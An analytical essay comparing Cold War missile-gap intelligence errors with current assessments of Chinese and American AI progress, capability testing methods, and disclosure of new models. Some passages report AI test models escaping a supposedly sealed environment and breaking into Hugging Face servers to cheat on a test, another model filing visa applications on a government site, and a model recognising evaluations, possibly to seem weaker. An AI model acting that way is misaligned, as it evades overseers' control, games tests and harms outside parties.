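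Many Americans also concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a predicted lead that became known as the missile gap. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in papers that year.

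The agencies' next major forecast, which they approved in February 1960, turned out like this:

| Date | Agencies' joint forecast of ICBMs on launchers | Air force forecast | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird reprint, trace the error to the reasonable assumption that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon that needed huge support facilities and could not stay fueled for long. The Soviets decided to build very few and wait for better models.

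Some of the evidence did point to the right conclusion. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July. By August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme after all. Yet it still thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, a figure that fit its earlier view of the programme's pace.

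The air force consistently gave the highest forecasts and stood to gain most from them, since a large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles. In an August 1960 estimate, it predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA predicted 400, and the army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, predicted 200. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate. The services' interests explain much of the spread, but not why even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true number.

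Politics made it harder to correct the error. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, presented lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the agencies had changed their standard. They had begun to estimate what the Soviets probably intended to build, rather than what they could build. This was a better question, but to a suspicious senator it looked like a way to dismiss the problem.

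The analysts also had to prove a negative. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and called four others possible. The air force concluded that the searchers were missing the missiles. This objection had some merit, because a failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have found something. American U-2 spy planes had photographed little of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped their flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, which ended the flights.

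Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, found a way to assess the Soviet missile programme without the missing photographs. They asked American contractors what it took to build missile bases and calculated that a large Soviet programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers. They saw no sign of construction on that scale. Assuming that the Soviets worked as the Americans did was useful here, because pouring concrete for a launch site takes much the same effort in any country. The same assumption had failed with the SS-6, where the question was what the Soviets would choose to build.

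Independent evidence settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Neither source was enough alone, and in June 1961 the joint estimate still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 ICBMs, when they had four. By September the outside panel had concluded that they had no more than 25 working launch pads. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, which the US State Department later published, the agencies said that their estimate had firmer support than ever before. The United States was ahead in missiles by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

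### American fear of Chinese AI

In December 2026 Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the think tank GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk that Americans fear China's progress more than the measurements justify. She sorts the reasons people give for that fear into six beliefs, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are about the talent, electricity and data that go into AI, and three are about how widely people sell, share and use it. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

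She cites evidence against the beliefs about inputs. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Raw data matters less than it did, even if China's surveillance system collects a great deal of it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5 per cent of their combined computing power in early 2024 on post-training, the later stage that refines a model with specialised data and exercises. It projects that this share will reach 55 per cent by late 2026. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's large electricity supply.

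Most of this is persuasive, but the talent figure tracks only people who had already moved to the United States. It can't show how good the researchers who never left China are, and those are the people DeepSeek's supporters point to.

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits her account. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was a little afraid because the model had dispelled the illusion that the United States was pulling further ahead. In August, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) described the mood in American politics and technology as close to panic. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

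The July alarm may still have been reasonable despite the drop, since Kimi had come close and fell only because other companies released better models. Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, still calls the gap "narrow and fragile", though she is critical of alarmism and told Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

US officials also express both confidence and alarm about the country's lead over China in AI. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States must not lose the AI arms race. Both statements can be true, but Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

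An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It puts the American lead over open Chinese models at three to six months and calls that effectively meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes of the security firm Binary Defense adds that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use faster.

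This is a good argument against relying on a lead, but it also weakens the case for panic. If armies need years, China won't gain much on the battlefield by closing a gap of a few months. The argument doesn't apply to breaking into computer networks, where even a few months could matter. The United States may have a lead of only a few months. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu AI promised a Chinese model on a par with Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027.

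Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, another security firm, raises a more difficult objection in the same piece, which is that China has models it doesn't release, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public tests suggest. Alibaba and ByteDance already keep their best models closed, and outsiders may soon see even less. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discusses a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry has met companies to talk about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off access, but that it has no plans to do so now.

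Chinese lab leaders can see their own unreleased models, and their public comments in early 2026 didn't suggest a secret lead. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. They may have had reasons to sound modest, and they were speaking before Kimi K3, but they attributed the gap to a shortage of computing power that other observers confirm.

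The size of that shortage is much less certain. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, while the Institute for Progress's figure is 16 times. The Chinese executives described US infrastructure as ten to 100 times as large as China's.

The evidence therefore favours Qian on the models people can test, and makes a large hidden Chinese lead unlikely, but it can't rule one out. If a Chinese lab had made a jump and kept it in-house, its public models would score about the same as they do now.

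## How a claimed AI capability is checked

When a company announces a powerful new model, its rivals want to know whether the model can do what the company says, how the company built it and at what cost, and how soon anyone else could match it. These questions need different evidence. Outsiders can find out what a model does by giving it tasks, but this doesn't reveal what it cost to train, as with DeepSeek R1. To judge how soon other developers will catch up, observers have to examine those developers and how long they took to match earlier models.

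A model that solves a hard task it has never seen before has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Scores therefore tend to understate what a model can do, though they can overstate it if the questions have leaked into its training data. A tester with more access to the model can rule out more of these errors.

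### The developer's own figures

A developer knows its model better than anyone, but it also decides which results to publish. DeepSeek's figures for its open-weight model V4 Pro put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had reported real results. When CAISI reran one of its tests, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, it got the same result. But DeepSeek and CAISI had mostly chosen different tests, and CAISI had fixed its list before seeing any scores.

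| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
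| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests in the table. Leaked questions could explain part of this contrast, because CAISI keeps PortBench private and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. Leaks can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from an existing university platform and doesn't list among its leak-proof tests. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate these models, since every score is above 90 per cent.

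To turn such results into a lag in months, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then compares a Chinese model's ability with the trend among American models by release date. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if the DeepSeek model solves it half the time.

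The formula assumes that all models find the same tasks hard, which is a rather poor fit for a model as uneven as DeepSeek's. The lag is also an average over five subjects, so it can be longer or shorter in the subject that matters most to the observer. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, was about as good overall as an American model from six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one from only four months earlier.

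### Tests through a public service

Anyone with an account can test a public model with their own questions, but they don't control the computers that run it. The provider may add filters or change settings, and it receives the questions, so a secret test is less secret once it has been run. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits AI models, found that the hosting provider's filters affected some of its results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

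The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability together in July 2026 and published their first results a week after its launch, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The hosting arrangement limited them to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and must try to turn them into working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious result an attacker can get is the power to run any code on the target, which the American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

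The other main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The averages are only a rough guide because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

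Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven. For a defender, that one success may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try again. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Real networks can be harder to attack, since the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from them.

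### Hidden tests run by outsiders

Keeping questions private makes it harder to train for a test, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote them. DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI chooses its tests in advance, which gives some protection against bias. So does the British institute's separate work, which also puts Chinese models behind.

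A private test from November 2026 suggests the opposite. The Israeli company A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them, and used them to compare two Chinese models with five from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across three runs.

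This is evidence that cheap Chinese models are good at some hacking work, but it is weaker evidence about the strongest models. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 per cent and 86 per cent is one flaw, 13 against 12. The test did not include Anthropic's models. A Security also gave each model 100 leads and ran it inside the company's own system of four cooperating agents, which did some of the organising that a model must do for itself in a long attack. If the company used the ordinary public versions of the American models, their safeguards may also have lowered their scores.

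### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model, called scaffolding or a harness, can greatly change the model's score. It gives the model the task, carries out its actions and controls what it sees next. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The test places models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

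A model can take in only so much text at once, and the record of a long game can exceed that limit. Context management means choosing which parts of the record to keep, shorten or drop. A model that loses track of what it has already tried may repeat its mistakes, even if it reasons well about the text it still has.

The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because the standard harness treats all developers' models alike. Even that was a large advance on the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. The 99.9 per cent score measures what somebody could do with Astra and OpenAI's tools. A government worried about a rival's system should care about this score, because the rival will use whatever tools work best. But comparing it with Claude's 30.2 per cent would be unfair, since Claude might also do better with tools that Anthropic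 had designed for it.

Both scores are for the same model on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, meaning it had almost no room left to score higher. The foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Neither score shows what Astra cost to train or how soon another lab could match it.

### Weights on the tester's own hardware

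Published weights solve several of these problems. Testers can run the same model as often as they like, choose the settings and keep their questions from the developer. They can also remove the model's safeguards, or train it further to see what else it can do. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers with Nvidia chips, and repeated DeepSeek's science result partly to make sure a mistake in its own setup wasn't lowering the scores. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on self-contained technical tasks, including some that involved breaking into browsers.

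UK AISI also avoided the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026 it estimated that they trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

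The two models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models when it was new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek lagged by more than that on long attacks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats results from simulated networks as weaker evidence than results from short tasks, because the institute has fewer networks than tasks. When a model gets stuck in a network, the testers also can't always tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The testers didn't tune their setup for the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

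The British estimate is consistent with Kimi K3's poor showing in the same month because it measures the gap in months rather than points. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. A Chinese model that matched the best American model of February would therefore be only a few months behind in June, but far behind in ability. UK AISI says its results don't predict whether Chinese developers can repeat the April jump in the usual time.

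Price also complicates the comparison. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek sometimes completes the attack, rather than always getting stuck at the same step.

Testers can run a model's weights, but they can't check trillions of parameters one by one for a hidden instruction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This worry is reasonable for any model, but no clean test result could fully settle it, so the worry alone isn't evidence that a particular model contains something hidden.

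Good tests also take time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 more than three weeks (22 days) after the model's release, and even the first, partial results for Kimi K3 took a week. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the center's report. Three days might be enough to rerun a few prepared tests and correct an exaggerated announcement, but probably not to look for abilities that the developer hasn't mentioned.

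### Evaluators inside the lab

Testing a closed model's full ability requires its developer's help, which CAISI and UK AISI had when they ran American models without safeguards. An evaluator working inside the lab could also test models before release, try the lab's best scaffolding, and read the training records and bills. Only an inside evaluation could directly establish both what an unreleased model can do and what it cost.

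A check depends on what the lab chooses to show. The lab could withhold a model, or a tool that makes a model much stronger. The model may also behave differently during a test. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested. Recognising a test makes a reassuring result harder to trust, particularly if the model has something to gain by seeming weak, although it doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour.

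Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator's findings, and a rival government may not. American officials are unlikely to be allowed to work inside DeepSeek, or Chinese officials inside OpenAI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and separately asks American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. More money would help CAISI test the models it can access, but not those a foreign lab keeps in-house.

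### Mathematical proofs

Sometimes a developer publishes a result that outsiders can check without the model. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concluded that it can, and came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

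With a Lean proof, people have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, and the computer checks the reasoning. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. But the check covers only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the difference with a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that

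p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof was wrong on purpose. It factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is actually 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra corrected the error in its translation and produced valid code, so anyone who took the successful check as a verdict on the original proof would have been misled.

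Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The written proof uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function to control one quantity, while the code needs five, so the code proves a weaker bound in a different way. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

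The result therefore looks sound, but it is narrower than the announcement may suggest. OpenAI's proof adds an outside force to the fluid. The Clay problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without one, which the proof leaves open, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's work on two of them. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating needles, in any number of dimensions. The other was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI kept that proof private while five outside physicists decided what to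 do with it.

The physicists accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, and that they published the code, which is about a million lines long. The written proof was still private, and they didn't claim to understand it fully. So outsiders can check that the theorem holds but can't yet study the explanation. The result covers only the first half of the Clay problem. The second half, about why the theory should contain no massless particles, is still open.

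Such proofs are strong evidence that OpenAI has a system that can produce them, but they give little information about how often it fails. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that it set the model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and that Navier–Stokes took about 88 hours. A reader who sees only the successes can't work out the model's success rate or how well it does on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

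How the system found the proof is also unclear. According to ITHome, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of the model in parallel, but its researcher Noam Brown guessed that this contributed less than 10 per cent of the success. Several groups of reviewers doubt that the proof follows the earlier Spanish work that OpenAI linked it to. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been putting drafts on related problems into OpenAI's coding tool, and questioned whether the model had benefited from them. OpenAI investigated and denied that it had. Checking the finished proof can't settle this dispute, because its correctness doesn't depend on where the ideas came from.

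Buckmaster's work is better evidence on how soon others could match OpenAI. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on their project for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's tools, and had a breakthrough in August, before OpenAI began its attempt. On 20 November they announced a Navier–Stokes solution stronger than OpenAI's, though nobody outside their team had yet checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic in mathematics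 in September, it was probably gone by the end of November.

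## When the jump is disclosed, and to whom

When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, it also revealed to its rivals that it had a model they had never seen. States with secret weapons have long faced the same choice between disclosing and keeping quiet, and a rival that discovers such a weapon has to decide whether to admit that it knows.

### Why a holder might reveal a secret weapon

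A secret weapon can't deter anyone. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country. An American general launches an attack before the Soviets have announced the machine. But announcing a weapon also gives the rival a chance to counter it.

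Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry a state can gain politically by revealing secret weapons that make it look strong. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal them, which Green and Long consider too simple for this kind of rivalry. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it doubts that the rival can counter it, and when the capability isn't unique, because the state then has something to fall back on if the rival does find a counter.

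Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. In a simplified version, a navy that can find its rival's submarines only by listening for one noisy pump should say nothing, because the rival could replace the pump as soon as it heard. If the navy has several ways of finding them, it can lose one and still track them, and admitting that it can find them might make the rival more cautious.

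The holder can also reveal only part of the secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. He adds that crews may use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from practising with it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes using partial disclosure to make rivals waste money on defences against something they only half understand. Observers therefore can't judge a weapon only by what its holder reveals. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, but Holmes says the American ships had far superior missiles out of sight inside their hulls.

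*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the further danger that the technology spreads. This matters a great deal in AI, where other labs can learn what to try just from hearing that something is possible.

### Potsdam, July 1945

Four years before the Soviet test, Truman had to decide whether to tell Stalin about the American bomb. American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman's conference with Stalin and Winston Churchill began at Potsdam, near Berlin. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, wanted to tell Stalin nothing. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned that staying silent and then using the bomb soon afterwards could damage trust between the allies. Truman and Churchill were reluctant to tell him until they heard how well the test had gone. Churchill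 then began to see the bomb as a useful argument in the negotiations.

On the evening of 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin during a break. He left his own interpreter behind so that the conversation would look casual, and nobody wrote down what they said. In Byrnes's account, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new bomb, far more destructive than any other, and would use it soon unless Japan surrendered. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the United States would use it. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that Truman never used the word "atomic".

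Byrnes concluded that Stalin hadn't understood. In 1959 Truman still insisted that Stalin had known nothing about the bomb. But as Gordin explains, Soviet archives show that Stalin already knew quite a lot. According to Marshal Georgii Zhukov, who was there, Stalin told Molotov the same evening that they needed to talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work.

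Green and Long's two conditions conflict here. There was no defence against the bomb, and the Soviets needed years to build their own, which favoured revealing it. The United States had nothing else like it, which favoured secrecy. The choice mattered less than either condition suggests, because the Americans were about to reveal the bomb by dropping it. Truman had little to lose by telling Stalin. He also had little to gain, because although Zhukov took the hint as political blackmail, it was too vague to bargain with.

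Gordin thinks Truman appears to have sped up the Soviet project. If so, it was probably by only a couple of weeks, since the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August would have given Stalin the same reason to hurry.

### What an observer risks by speaking or staying silent

Stalin had also discovered a rival's secret, and his calm protected his sources. If he had shown that he knew what Truman meant, the Americans might have started looking for his spies. Molotov was less careful. The day after Hiroshima, he told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman noticed something like a smirk and became convinced that Moscow had already known about the bomb.

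An observer that discloses a rival's jump risks revealing how it detected the jump. It can reduce this risk by announcing the finding without the method, as Truman did with the Soviet atomic test in 1949, but the rival still learns that some detection method works. Disclosure can also cause alarm at home, and if the finding turns out to be wrong, people will be slower to believe the next one.

Staying silent has other risks. Someone may leak the news, and the public may then wonder what else its government is hiding. Allies who haven't heard can't prepare. A government can tell a few allies before the public, as Truman told the British in 1949, but anyone it tells could leak the news.

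The risk of disclosing a jump also depends on how the observer learned of it. CAISI exposed no spy when it published its tests of DeepSeek's open-weight model, because anyone could download the model. A government that learned of an unreleased Chinese model from someone inside the lab would have to protect its source as carefully as Stalin protected his spies in the Manhattan Project.

According to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, CAISI has since suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of some AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to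 the president will increase the centre's budget, which is currently $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Both could happen, but more money wouldn't make up for the missing reports. If CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger, found a danger and kept it secret, or never tested the model.

### The time between a model's existence and its announcement

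At first, usually only the lab's own staff can see a new model. A ChinaTalk writer estimated that American labs often keep their best models in-house for months. Governments may hear something earlier because the labs employ people to brief them. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, describes part of his job as preparing policymakers for what is coming. Such briefings are useful, but the company chooses what they include.

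The delay matters more because a lab can use the model before releasing it to write code, run experiments and train the next model. OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A rival that judges a lab by its public models may therefore be looking at tools the lab has already replaced. If internal models speed up research enough, the lab's lead could grow before anyone outside knows about it.

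An unreleased model can also affect people who don't know it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in what it believed was a sealed environment. The models got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the public model library, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved.

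Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October, five months after the first application, although the company may not have noticed the problem until long after May.

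### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI disclosed Astra in stages over about a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Astra exists and has solved ten long-standing mathematics problems |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | It has paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run is still on hold |
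| 1 September | Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations can start using Astra |

The first date comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), and the rest from OpenAI's notices and press coverage of the launch. "Critical" is the higher of the two hacking danger levels OpenAI has assigned to recent models. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

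OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached the conclusion behind its 7 August warning the night before, after several days of tests. It promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

The public learned of the danger within a day of OpenAI's decision, but an unknown time after the model was created. None of the three notices gives the date when employees began using Astra. For the 32 days between the mathematics announcement and the first release, outsiders knew about the model but couldn't try it. That period doesn't measure how long OpenAI had sole access.

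By September OpenAI had better evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 per cent. Since Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests it broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system. These results are strong, but OpenAI is reporting on its own model.

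OpenAI's behavior makes its claim more believable. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it says that its new security requirements were very costly to its research and delayed it. A company that was just boasting would have little reason to slow its own work. But the pauses are only partial evidence about Astra, because OpenAI made some of them in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

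OpenAI also had a commercial reason to speak, because warning that a model is unusually dangerous signals to customers and investors that it is unusually capable. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and compares the release with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Ordinary customers would get Astra within days, but OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

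Green and Long's argument helps explain why OpenAI could reveal so much without losing much. A single software flaw is easy to counter, because the software's makers can repair it once they know about it. OpenAI was giving up two possible weapons by reporting the flaws Astra had found to the software's maintainers, but it kept the ability to find more, which rivals can't remove by repairing a few flaws. A government that wanted to use the flaws for spying would have had good reason to hide them, and might have hidden the model too, so that its targets didn't start looking for weaknesses.

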